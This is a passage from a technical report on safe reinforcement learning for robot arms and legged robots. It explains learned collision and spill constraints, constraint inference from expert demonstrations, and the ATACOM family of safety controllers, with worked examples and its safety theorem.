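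Other recent work measures distance in joint angles instead of metres. How far a joint can turn before closing a 15 cm gap depends on the arm's pose. The shoulder can turn 0.3 rad toward an obstacle when the arm is extended and the query point is 0.5 m from the shoulder axis, but about 1.5 rad when the arm is folded and the point is 0.1 m from the axis. *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) gives this nonlinearity as the reason for using a configuration-space distance, the distance from the current joint angles to the nearest set of joint angles in collision. The gradient of this distance has the same length everywhere, which, for an arm under velocity control, would rule out the vanishing slopes that an engineer has to look for in a hand-written constraint.

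Such a field also gives the radius of a collision-free ball around each safe configuration. If the distance is 0.3 rad, every configuration within a combined joint change of 0.3 rad is free of collisions. *Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) uses these balls for planning and follows the gradient to find larger ones. The guarantee assumes an exact distance, so if the network's estimate may be wrong by 0.05 rad, the radius must shrink to 0.25 rad.

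*CSSDF-Net* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines self-collision and collisions with the surroundings in one joint-space field. The paper reports stable gradients on a planar arm and a seven-joint arm, and the method accepts point clouds of scenes outside its training data. The experiments use the field to plan and correct trajectories, so they don't show how it would work as a constraint on a policy that is still learning.

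Computing distances between simple shapes may not require a network. *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance* (2026) computes them directly for robots moving in a plane, if the robot's outline and the parts of the obstacles are convex polygons.

### Failures that people can label

For the open bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used labelled images of spills to build what they call a latent safety filter.

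The researchers recorded 1,300 short trajectories with a Franka Research 3 arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator lifted the bag without spilling anything, and in another 150 the operator spilled sweets on the table. Two cameras took 15 images a second, and the researchers marked by hand the images that showed a spill.

The method first trains a world model on the recordings, without needing failure labels. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state y. A second network predicts the next latent state from y and the robot's action. Together, they let a computer try out actions without moving the arm.

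The labels then train a classifier k(y). In this report's sign convention, where the original has the opposite sign, the loss for one observation is

- max(0, m + k(y)) if the observation is safe;
- max(0, m − k(y)) if it is a failure.

The loss is zero once k is at most −m for a safe observation or at least m for a failure, where m is a small positive margin. A bag lying flat and a bag about to tip over can therefore have the same k if nothing has fallen out of either. Because k doesn't measure how close a spill is, its slope is a poor guide for a controller.

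To find out whether a spill is still avoidable, the method computes a second function, W:

W(y) = max{k(y), minₐ E[W(y′)]}

Here y′ is the next latent state after action a. Apart from the averaging over uncertain predictions, W is the highest value that k will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. Just after the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag, k might still be −0.5, even though every action leads to a spill with k = 0.5. Then W = 0.5, and the state already counts as unsafe. If some sequence of actions instead keeps k at −0.5, W is −0.5. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

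The latent state for the sweets has nearly 100,000 numbers, far too many to solve for W exactly. Nakamura and colleagues instead approximate W by reinforcement learning, with a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. This training takes place inside the world model, so the robot spills nothing during it. It also produces a fallback policy trained to keep W low. During operation, the world model predicts the result of the next proposed action. The filter allows the action if the predicted W is below −0.3, and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

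This filter needs no gradient while the robot is running. The gradient of W does help train the fallback policy, because differentiating W through the predicted next state shows how to improve an action. In principle, ATACOM could use the same gradient as J(s)G(s), but the gradient would then have to be accurate at every step near the boundary, which the experiments did not test.

### The experiments with the latent safety filter

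A test with a simulated car compared the filter's classification of states as safe or unsafe with the exact answer. The car drove at a constant 1 m/s and had to steer around a round obstacle, using camera images and its heading. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, and a version with access to the car's true position did so from 246.

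In another simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a distance constraint would have been too strict. In one failed run, the classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, while W flagged it at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A comparison method that estimates the risk of a violation reduced falls to 22% of runs in its stricter setting, but the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of them.

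The tests on the real Franka arm used two policies trained by imitation. The weak one learned from demonstrations in which an operator lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it (reported as 73.4% and 26.4%). If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about 3% of such experiments. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four lost a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. The strong policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped one sweet in one of 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

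The 15 runs in each condition include only those in which the arm grasped the bag. Four spills in 15 runs is a clear improvement for sweets, but it falls far short of a constraint that holds at every step.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth over the table, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but the world model could not predict how the new ones would move. Such errors are hard to detect in advance because the images may look familiar.

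Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. When the researchers omitted right turns from the car's training data, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The world model needs some examples of failure to predict failures, and every new constraint requires another calculation of W. The method has no formal guarantee in practice because the world model, the classifier and W can each be wrong.

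### What an expert avoids

When labelled failures are unavailable or too dangerous to produce, recordings of safe behaviour still contain some information about the constraint. For example, if an expert carries a cup around a laptop although the direct path over it is shorter, the detour suggests that the space above the laptop is off limits.

The inference requires knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose the reward r = x grows as a robot's hand moves forward, yet the expert always stops at x = 0.4 m. A constraint must be holding the hand back, and k = x − 0.4 fits. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard tool in optimisation, express this idea. At the expert's stopping point, they require

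∇r = λ∇k, with λ ≥ 0 and λk = 0

The reward and k both have slope 1, so λ = 1. Where the constraint is not at its limit, λ must be zero, and the expert has no reason to give up reward.

But k = 10(x − 0.4) fits equally well, with λ = 0.1. We can infer from the demonstrations where the limit is and which way k increases, but not how steeply. We also can't infer how far the forbidden region extends, because the expert would behave the same way whether it ended at x = 0.5 or continued to the wall. In the laptop example, the expert's path touches only the near edge of the forbidden region. If the expert took a wider detour than necessary, even the location of that edge is uncertain.

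Different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, as Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Earlier methods usually look for the smallest such set. This avoids needless restrictions, but it assumes that an area is safe unless the demonstrations suggest otherwise, which is risky when a robot works near a person.

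### Imagining what the expert could have gained

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model to generate the examples of unsafe behaviour that the demonstrations lack. Their method, CF-KKT, first uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly at random, and predicts where the changed actions would have led. If the predicted path earns more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats that path as a likely constraint violation.

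A perfect expert would have taken any better path that was allowed. The paper proves that a path with a higher return than the expert's must violate the constraint at least once if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions of motion and future reward are exact. A human expert is not globally optimal and may overlook a better path that is safe. If the model finds such a path, CF-KKT will count it as unsafe.

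The method trains a network k so that its average value along these imagined paths exceeds a positive margin. On the demonstrations, it penalises positive values of k and departures from a simplified form of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Using the average is a compromise, because the proof guarantees only that each path contains at least one unsafe step, and the other steps may be safe.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned unsafe region with the true one in four simulated mazes. For this comparison, they marked the 15% of each map with the highest k as unsafe. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe policies, reached 0.425. This shows that k is highest in roughly the right places, but not that it crosses zero at the right boundary.

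The tests on simulated walking and running robots did use k = 0 as the boundary. CF-KKT learned from 50,000 steps of expert data, while the competing methods also had 200,000 steps from other policies. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, the average fell from 82.3 to 15.3 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and the reward rose slightly.

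If an engineer knows the form of the constraint and only a number is missing, one demonstration may be enough to estimate it. In a task where a simulated robot had to keep its position x at or above −3, a related method from the same paper estimated the limit as −2.98. For another robot with the same limit, the method estimated −2.05, which is 0.95 too strict. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for that second robot, which would have let it go too far.

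CF-KKT produces a differentiable k with the sign that ATACOM needs. However, the experiments used k only to classify states as safe or unsafe, both to plan paths through the mazes and to filter the data before training a policy. They don't show whether the slope of k is good enough for control. An engineer would at least have to rescale k, since the demonstrations don't determine its steepness. All the tests were in simulation, and the main method assumes a known, differentiable reward.

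### Learning to be safe without a constraint function

Papadopoulos and Vouros respond to the ambiguity by not estimating a constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to classify whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the robot receives a penalty instead of the task reward. The algorithm also caps the estimated value of an action in these states at the value of a demonstrated action. This makes the policy less likely to enter unfamiliar states because of an overoptimistic estimate.

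The SafeQIL experiments used 40 recorded human demonstrations for each of four simulated navigation and pushing tasks. Compared with the same learning algorithm without any safety measure, SafeQIL reduced the cost of violations by 30% to 92%. In the task with the smallest improvement, the cost fell from 49.2 to 34.2 per episode, and the reward dropped from 27.5 to 5.3. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero in every task.

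SafeQIL learns which states are familiar while the policy is already exploring, so violations can occur during training. It also does not produce a constraint function k that a controller could keep below zero. The familiarity network has a gradient, but it points toward states the expert visited, and an unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous.

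## Turning both kinds of constraint into one safe action

At every control step, ATACOM converts the policy's action a into a control u that keeps the constraint functions at or below zero. Far from all limits, u is almost the same as a. Near a limit, ATACOM slows motion toward the limit but does not change motion along it.

### One list for written and learned constraints

The calculation begins by stacking the K constraint functions in one vector, k(s) = (k₁(s), …, k_K(s)), and their gradients in a matrix J(s) with one row per constraint. For the TIAGo++ reaching into a shelf, the vector has 34 entries, including the nine learned constraints and the hand-specified joint limits.

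From here on, ATACOM uses only k, J, the robot's model and the speed of any moving obstacle. An entry of −0.2 with gradient (0, −1) has the same effect whether it came from a data sheet or a network, so the method can enforce both kinds of constraint together. It therefore also relies on the network's values as completely as on the data sheet's.

### From inequalities to a surface

An inequality such as k ≤ 0 doesn't tell a controller which way to move while the robot is inside the safe set. ATACOM therefore gives each constraint a slack variable μᵢ = −kᵢ(s) and works with the equation

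c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ = 0

The pairs of state and slack that satisfy this equation with μ ≥ 0 form the constraint manifold. For the single constraint k = s ≤ 0, the manifold is the half-line μ = −s, which starts at the origin. The state s is safe as long as the pair stays on this half-line, and moving only along a line or surface is enough to stay on it.

The slack has its own equation of motion:

μ̇ᵢ = αᵢ(μᵢ) vᵢ

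The virtual control vᵢ exists only in the calculation. The function αᵢ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the slack can change only slowly when it is near zero. Liu and colleagues also require αᵢ to be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. With a bounded virtual control, the slack can shrink no faster than exponentially, so it cannot reach zero in finite time. The first ATACOM paper used ½μ² in place of μ, which lets the distance to the limit shrink at a rate proportional to its square root, fast enough to reach zero in finite time.

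A common choice is α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1, where β sets how close to a limit the robot can come before ATACOM noticeably slows it. The examples below use β = 3 per metre.

Combining the robot's model with the slack equation gives the rate of change of c:

ċ = ψ + J_u (u, v), with J_u = [ J(s)G(s)  A(μ) ]

Here (u, v) is the column vector of real and virtual controls, ψ is the constraint drift, and A(μ) is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries αᵢ(μᵢ). For a robot under acceleration control, the same calculation applies to the modified constraint ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0.

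### The three terms of the controller

ATACOM chooses the real and virtual controls together:

(u, v) = −J_u†ψ − λJ_u†c + B a

J_u† is the pseudoinverse of J_u, which finds the smallest combination of controls that produces a required change in c.

**Drift compensation.** The first term, −J_u†ψ, cancels changes the robot did not cause. In the earlier example of a hand approaching the arm at 0.5 m/s, the slack is 0.25 m. If a point on the arm can move freely along the line to the hand, the term makes it retreat at ψ/(1 + α²). With α = exp(0.75) − 1 = 1.12, the point retreats at 0.22 m/s and the slack shrinks at the remaining 0.28 m/s. With 0.10 m of slack, the point retreats at 0.45 m/s, and at the limit it matches the hand's 0.5 m/s.

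If the hand moves away, ψ is negative, and the same term would pull the arm after it. ATACOM therefore replaces negative entries of ψ with zero, which Liu and colleagues call drift clipping. They tested it on a simulated robot constantly commanded to move in one direction while an obstacle crossed its path. The robot followed the departing obstacle without clipping, but soon returned to its original direction when clipping was used.

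The second term, −λJ_u†c, returns the robot to the manifold. It is zero while the robot is safe, because ATACOM resets each slack to −kᵢ at every step. If kᵢ becomes positive, the slack can't equal −kᵢ because it can't be negative, so the software sets it to a tiny positive number and c roughly equals the violation. The term then makes the violation decay at the rate λ. With λ = 10 per second, a robot 1 cm past a limit starts moving back at 0.1 m/s and halves the violation about every 0.07 seconds.

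Small violations can occur even with a perfect model, because the robot holds each command for a whole control step while the boundary of the safe region may curve. For example, if a robot at the edge of a circular workspace with a radius of 0.5 m moves 1 cm along the tangent, it ends up 0.1 mm outside.

**Free motion.** The columns of B in the third term are directions that satisfy J_u B = 0, so moving along them leaves k plus slack unchanged. B has one column for each of the robot's controls. For instance, the air hockey arm has seven joint velocities and 21 constraints. Each constraint adds one virtual control and one equation, so there are 28 controls and 21 equations, which leaves seven free directions. The policy outputs seven numbers, as it would without constraints, but each number now specifies a movement along the manifold.

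During training, the policy draws a random action a, ATACOM converts it to u, and the robot executes u. The learning algorithm stores the state, the requested action a, the next state and the reward. The algorithm can treat ATACOM as part of the robot, so it needs no special handling of constraints. Liu and colleagues (2021) tried five standard algorithms on a simulated point that had to travel around a circle, stay above a certain height and obey speed limits. All five learned the task with small violations, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards randomness in the policy, did best.

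### A worked example

A robot moves in a plane under ideal velocity control, so the drift f is zero and G is the identity matrix. An engineer has written the limit k₁ = x − x_max, and the robot is 0.1 m away from it. A person is in the −y direction, and the network estimates the distance to them as 0.30 m. The threshold is 0.10 m, so k₂ = 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.2. The distance grows in the +y direction, so the gradient of k₂ is (0, −1).

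The slacks are 0.1 and 0.2, which gives

α(0.1) = exp(0.3) − 1 ≈ 0.35

α(0.2) = exp(0.6) − 1 ≈ 0.82

and

```
         | 1    0   0.35   0   |
J_u  =   |                     |
         | 0   −1    0    0.82 |
```

The first two columns belong to the robot's velocities in x and y, and the last two to the virtual controls. Two unit vectors that J_u maps to zero are

b₁ = (0.33, 0, −0.94, 0)

b₂ = (0, 0.64, 0, 0.77)

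The first row confirms b₁, because 0.33 − 0.35 × 0.94 is zero up to rounding. The entry 0.33 is α/√(1 + α²) with α = 0.35, and 0.64 is the same expression with α = 0.82.

Suppose the policy requests (1, −1), which is 1 m/s toward each limit. The free-motion term gives b₁ − b₂ = (0.33, −0.64, −0.94, −0.77), so the robot moves at (0.33, −0.64) m/s. The first slack shrinks at 0.35 × 0.94 = 0.33 m/s and the second at 0.64 m/s, the same speeds at which the robot approaches the two limits.

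If the policy keeps outputting the same action, both components continue to fall. With 0.01 m left in x, the robot approaches that limit at only 0.03 m/s. At the limit, α is zero and so is the x component, but the robot can still move in y. The learned limit likewise stops the robot from moving in the −y direction when k₂ = 0.

### Keeping the meaning of an action stable

Other vectors could replace b₁ and b₂, because any linear combination of them, such as −b₁, also satisfies J_u b = 0. A standard matrix routine could return b₁ in one state and −b₁ in a neighbouring one. The same policy output would then move the robot toward the wall in the first state and away from it in the second, which would make learning very difficult.

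Liu and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that Werner Rheinboldt published in 1988. It takes any orthonormal basis B and rotates it to match a fixed reference T as closely as possible. In ATACOM, the columns of T are the robot's original control axes, with zeros for the slacks. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the matrix BᵀT.
2. Decompose it as UΣVᵀ, with rotations (possibly including reflections) U and V and a diagonal matrix Σ.
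3. Replace B with BUVᵀ.

The basis depends only on the current state and slack, regardless of the path the robot took to reach them. In the worked example, the algorithm changes −b₁ back to b₁ so that a request for positive x produces positive x.

Writing H for J(s)G(s) and working through the algebra, the free-motion term reduces to u = S a, with

S = [ I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ + A²)⁻¹H ]^(1/2)

S is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the free-motion term never amplifies a request or turns it by more than 90 degrees. With a single constraint whose gradient with respect to the controls has length g, S multiplies the part of the request along that gradient by α/√(g² + α²) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged.

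A smooth basis doesn't always exist when the task includes equality constraints. For example, if a robot's hand must stay on the surface of a sphere, the "hairy ball" theorem rules out any smooth choice of two directions over the whole surface. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of reference for such cases to future work.

### The effect of β

A small β slows the robot far from the limit, while a large β lets it approach quickly and slows it late. Liu and colleagues compare the exponential function with a linear one, α(μ) = βμ. With a gradient of length 1, the robot keeps the following share of its requested speed toward a limit:

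| β (per metre) | Exponential, 0.1 m away | Exponential, 0.5 m away | Linear, 0.1 m away | Linear, 0.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 16% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 33% | 96% | 29% | 83% |
| 10 | 86% | 100% | 71% | 98% |

The exponential function interferes less at a distance, where there is little reason to restrict the robot.

Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations in simulation, with 25 training runs each. A point-shaped robot, receiving 100 commands per second, had to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle or leaving its workspace. It never hit the obstacle during training, and it learned to reach the target in time with every combination except the linear function with β = 0.3, which slowed it too much. Policies trained better with larger β and with the exponential function.

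The control frequency limits how large β can be. With a flat limit and the linear function, a robot with requested speed w uses up at most a fraction βwΔt of the remaining slack in a control step of length Δt, so it can't overshoot while βwΔt is below 1. At 1 m/s and 100 commands per second, β = 10 per metre gives 0.1, but β = 200 per metre gives 2, and a robot close to the limit could cross it in one step. A large β also causes numerical trouble. With β = 10 per metre and a slack of 2 m, the exponential function is already close to 500 million, and it appears in the same matrix as entries near 1.

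The scale of the constraint function matters too. In the air hockey task, Liu and colleagues used β = 2 for limits in both radians and metres. With this β, a joint 0.1 rad (about six degrees) from its limit keeps 22% of its requested speed toward the limit. A learned constraint may have an arbitrary scale, as it does when a network infers the constraint from demonstrations. If the network's k in the worked example were ten times as large everywhere, with the same boundary, a robot using the exponential function would keep 89% of its speed toward the limit at a distance of 0.1 m, instead of 33%. The linear function gives the same result at both scales, because the slack and the gradient grow by the same factor. An engineer who uses the exponential function should therefore rescale a learned constraint first or choose a separate β for it.

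### The safety theorem

In the 2025 journal paper, Liu and colleagues prove that ATACOM keeps a robot on the constraint manifold under these assumptions:

- The robot's model is exact and control-affine, and f and G have no sudden jumps. The states under consideration form a closed and bounded set that the robot does not leave.
- Every constraint function has continuous first derivatives.
- At least one state satisfies all the constraints.
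- Wherever constraints are at their limits, their rows in J(s)G(s) are linearly independent.
- In the region where the theorem applies, the motors can always produce a control that makes ψ + J_u (u, v) zero.
- The robot starts on the manifold or close enough to it, in a sense that the proof makes precise.

If the rows are independent, as assumed, the number of constraints at their limits at once can't exceed the robot's number of controls. The air hockey arm can therefore have at most seven of its 21 constraints at their limits, and a base with two driven wheels can have at most two. The assumption about the motors is harder to check. A separate problem arises when the available controls can't satisfy all the constraints.

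Under these assumptions, a robot that starts on the manifold stays on it, so every constraint function stays at or below zero. A robot that starts slightly outside the safe set approaches it.

The proof measures the distance from the manifold with V = ½cᵀc, which is zero on the manifold and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change is cᵀċ, and inserting the controller into ċ gives

V̇ = cᵀ(ψ − J_uJ_u†ψ − λJ_uJ_u†c + J_uB a)

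The first two terms cancel because the controls can compensate for the drift. The last term is zero because J_uB = 0. What remains is

V̇ = −λcᵀJ_uJ_u†c ≤ 0

so V never increases. The policy's action a no longer appears in the equation, so the result holds for an untrained policy as well as for a trained one.

The proof must also show that V does not stop falling before it reaches zero. LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard result in control theory, states that the robot approaches the set of states where V̇ can stay at zero. V̇ can stay at zero only where J_uᵀc = 0. Either c is zero and the robot is on the manifold, or the robot is at a singular point, where a constraint is violated but the gradients give no direction for correcting it. The theorem excludes singular points by requiring V to start below the smallest value it takes at any of them.

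The constraint k = 1 − s² has zero slope at its singular point, s = 0, where k = 1 and V = ½. (The paper gives V = 1, apparently leaving out the factor ½.) Every other violation has a smaller V, so under ideal velocity control the theorem covers every starting state except s = 0.

An exploring policy draws a new random action at each step, so the control jumps, but the basic theorem assumes that it varies continuously. Liu and colleagues handle this by treating each action as a separate system that runs until the next draw. These systems share the same V, and the result still holds if the time between draws doesn't shrink to zero. However, the proof assumes that u adjusts continuously while a stays fixed. A real controller also holds u fixed until the next step, so the method needs a high control frequency.

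Liu and colleagues also allow for bounded disturbances. If unmodelled motion is at most ω and the constraint gradient has length at most L, the controller reduces the violation to about Lω/λ. With L = 1, a disturbance of 0.05 m/s and λ = 10 per second, the violation is about 5 mm.

For a learned constraint, the theorem guarantees only that the network's output stays at or below zero, so guaranteeing the person's safety also requires a bound on the network's error near the body. The theorem also assumes that the network's slope is continuous. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope jumps and it doesn't strictly meet this assumption, but using smooth units instead satisfies it.

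### Slowing only motion toward a limit

The factor α/√(1 + α²) slows motion away from a limit as well as toward it. In the worked example, a request of (−1, 1) leads away from both limits, but the robot moves at only (−0.33, 0.64). The effect is stronger closer to a limit. With β = 3 per metre and a requested speed of 1 m/s, a robot 1 cm from a limit needs about 0.73 seconds to back off to 10 cm, compared with 0.09 seconds without the slowing. If the slack has fallen to 10⁻⁶ m, the smallest value in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the robot needs another three seconds to cover the first centimetre.

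Magliano (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, ran into this problem with a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. One constraint kept the robot's body at least 5 cm above the ground. This was meant to hold the robot up while it learned to balance, and should have had little effect later, because the body is about 22 cm above the ground in normal walking. With the original ATACOM, however, the policy was still violating the limit at the end of training. Almost 70% of the violations were smaller than 2 cm, which suggests that the robot had learned to rest on the limit. Standing up from there was difficult because ATACOM also slowed upward motion. A version that did not slow this motion earned a significantly higher reward across five training runs.

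Magliano and colleagues developed this version further in July 2026 as ATACOM with directional constraints. After compensating for the drift, it computes how fast the policy's action a would change each constraint function, Jᵢ(s)G(s)a. The constraint remains active if this rate is positive. If the rate is negative, the software replaces αᵢ with a very large number, so the slack absorbs the motion and the constraint has practically no effect on the basis. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

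In the worked example, the two versions give these velocities:

| Request | Original ATACOM | Directional constraints |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), toward both limits | (0.33, −0.64) | (0.33, −0.64) |
| (1, 1), toward the limit in x only | (0.33, 0.64) | (0.33, 1) |
| (−1, 1), away from both limits | (−0.33, 0.64) | (−1, 1) |

With a single limit, switching the constraint on or off causes no jump in the robot's velocity, because the switch happens when the request is parallel to the limit. Even when on, the constraint doesn't change such a request.

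Magliano and colleagues argue that, given a perfect model and perfect constraints, the new version keeps the original safety guarantee because it changes only how safe actions are treated. For this to hold, a requested action that leads away from a limit must still lead away from it after ATACOM adjusts the action for the other limits. They assume that the basis does not reverse actions, and they expect this to be true in most cases with the smooth basis.

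The assumption holds for limits at right angles, as in the worked example, but it can fail in a narrow corner. Suppose a robot is at the tip of a wedge between a floor, k₁ = −y, and a sloping ceiling, k₂ = 0.6x + 0.8y. The request (1, −1) changes k₂ at a rate of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the directional version leaves out the ceiling constraint. The floor constraint then removes the downward part of the request and leaves (1, 0), which raises k₂ at a rate of 0.6 and takes the robot through the ceiling. The original ATACOM would stop the robot in the corner. Computing the rates again after the adjustment would detect the error but would require a second pass.

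### Simulated tests of directional constraints

Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation, using SAC and 15 random seeds per method. The first task was air hockey with the KUKA arm. The second was a simpler version of air hockey with a three-joint planar arm, under velocity or acceleration control. In the third, a quadrotor followed a target along a figure of eight around a large cylinder. They measured violations by adding up max(k, 0) over each episode, so both the depth and the duration of a violation counted.

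Directional constraints led to faster learning in all of these tasks and better final performance overall. The benefit was particularly clear for the KUKA arm, which hit the puck faster and scored more often. There were generally fewer violations than with the original ATACOM, or about as many, except in the first epochs of training, when the greater freedom of movement led to more. Later, the policy could leave the area near a limit more easily and spent less time there. Both versions stayed close to zero violations throughout. The KUKA arm's faster motion may still cause small violations because the model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

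The early increase matters most for a robot that learns from scratch in the real world, because its actions are least predictable in the first epochs. It matters less if the policy trains in a simulator first and is only fine-tuned on the real robot.

The tests also included SAC without constraints, which failed to learn the KUKA task. With the quadrotor and the acceleration-controlled planar arm, its final policies performed somewhat better than those trained with directional constraints, but did so by continuing to violate the limits.

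Magliano and colleagues also varied β for the planar arm and the quadrotor, with five runs per setting. With directional constraints, the policies still performed well at low β, where ATACOM starts slowing the robot far from each limit. An engineer can therefore choose a more cautious β and lose less performance than with the original version. When the planar arm had to learn its constraints during training, directional constraints improved learning under velocity control but made no clear difference under acceleration control.

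## Learning a constraint while the policy trains

A constraint on the present state can still hold after an accident has become unavoidable. Suppose a cart must balance a pole, keeping it within 90° of vertical. If the cart can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it can rescue a pole at rest only if the pole leans less than about 17°, the angle whose tangent is 3/9.81. At 40° the constraint still holds by a wide margin, but the pole will fall whatever the cart does. The limit is smaller if the pole is already swinging outward or the rail is about to end. Like the prey in the earlier example, a mobile robot can be trapped in a corner before it breaks such a constraint.

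An engineer can cap how fast a single joint approaches its limit, as described earlier. For the cart, such a formula would have to combine the pole's angle and swing with the cart's speed, its available force and the remaining rail. In the master's thesis *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster (2024) points out that evasive action has to start long before the limit when a robot cannot drive all of its moving parts directly or its surroundings are unpredictable. The thesis and the 2024 paper by Günster and colleagues present D-ATACOM (Distributional ATACOM), which estimates from experience how much violation will follow from each state and gives that estimate to ATACOM as the constraint.

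### Adding up future violations

The quantity that D-ATACOM learns is the feasibility value function:

V_F(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0)], with s₀ = s

V_F(s) is the expected discounted sum of future violations if the robot starts in s and follows its current policy. Safe steps count as zero. If V_F(s) = 0, the policy keeps the robot safe from s onward.

The algorithm learns V_F without waiting for an episode to end. After each step from s to s′, it moves its estimate for s toward

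max(k(s), 0) + γV_F(s′)

This Bellman update passes information about a violation back to the states that led to it. Suppose the pole will cross its limit in three steps and stay 0.2 beyond it for three steps before the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the last unsafe step has a value of 0.2, the one before it 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the first 0.54. The three safe steps before them have values of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.40, going backwards in time. The network therefore learns a value of 0.40 for a state in which k is still negative.

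V_F adds up violations under the current policy, whereas W, the function in the latent safety filter for the bag of sweets, is the highest k that follows if the robot acts as safely as it can. A poor policy makes V_F positive in states from which a better policy would avoid violations. The region that D-ATACOM classifies as safe can therefore start small and grow as the policy improves.

### The average of the worst outcomes

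An expected value can hide a rare disaster. D-ATACOM therefore treats the sum of future violations as a random quantity and approximates it by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing c for max(k(s), 0), the targets for the network are

μ(s) = c + γE[μ(s′)]

σ²(s) = c² + 2γcE[μ(s′)] + γ²E[σ²(s′) + μ(s′)²] − μ(s)²

Training reduces the squared error in μ plus the squared error in σ.

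The constraint uses the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. An engineer chooses an accepted risk, such as 10%, and CVaR is then the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. For a Gaussian,

CVaR = μ + σφ(z)/(1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the accepted risk, z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, and φ is the standard normal density. (The paper prints the variance where this formula has σ, and where the second term of the variance target has the mean. Both appear to be slips.)

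Suppose a robot is in a safe state. With probability 0.9 it moves to a state with no violations ahead, and with probability 0.1 to one whose future violations add up to exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, μ is 0.09 and σ is 0.27. The CVaR depends on the accepted risk:

| Accepted risk | Multiplier of σ | Gaussian CVaR | True average of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
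| 90% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

At 10%, the Gaussian underestimates the danger because the real distribution has a small, distant second peak. Günster and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the quantiles directly, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. In their navigation task, this network did slightly worse than the Gaussian on both safety and reward, perhaps because they had tuned the other settings for the Gaussian.

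The final settings were not very cautious. The accepted risk was 50% in the navigation task and 90% in the other two, where the constraint was close to a limit on the plain average.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Requiring CVaR ≤ 0 would stop the robot everywhere, because the network's output for μ is always slightly above zero. D-ATACOM instead uses the constraint

CVaR(s) − δ ≤ 0

and adjusts the threshold δ after every episode. For each state the robot visited, the algorithm computes the discounted violation that actually followed and subtracts a budget set by the engineer. It then moves δ so that CVaR − δ comes closer to this difference.

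For example, with a budget of 1 and a predicted CVaR of 1.5, an observed violation of 0.8 gives a difference of −0.2, which pulls δ toward 1.7 and loosens the constraint. An observed violation of 2.0 gives a difference of 1 and moves δ toward 0.5. When predictions match what happens, δ settles near the budget. The rule also corrects for a network whose predictions are consistently too high or too low.

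In air hockey, Günster and colleagues compared this adaptive threshold δ with several fixed values. A low fixed δ slowed learning. It also delayed safe behaviour, because a robot that hardly moves collects little data about where the limits are. A high fixed δ allowed more violations. The adaptive threshold started high and then fell to a value that matched the budget.

When δ is positive, D-ATACOM tolerates some predicted violation. ATACOM's safety theorem applies at best to CVaR − δ, so with the learned constraint it doesn't guarantee a bound on k at every step.

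### Remembering failures

D-ATACOM uses the learning algorithm SAC, which trains on a replay buffer of past transitions. In these experiments the buffer held 200,000 transitions and training lasted a million steps, so a collision dropped out of the buffer after a fifth of the training. Once the policy became safe, the buffer would gradually lose its examples of unsafe transitions, and the estimate of V_F would become too optimistic. D-ATACOM therefore copies each unsafe transition into a smaller, separate buffer and draws part of every training batch from it.

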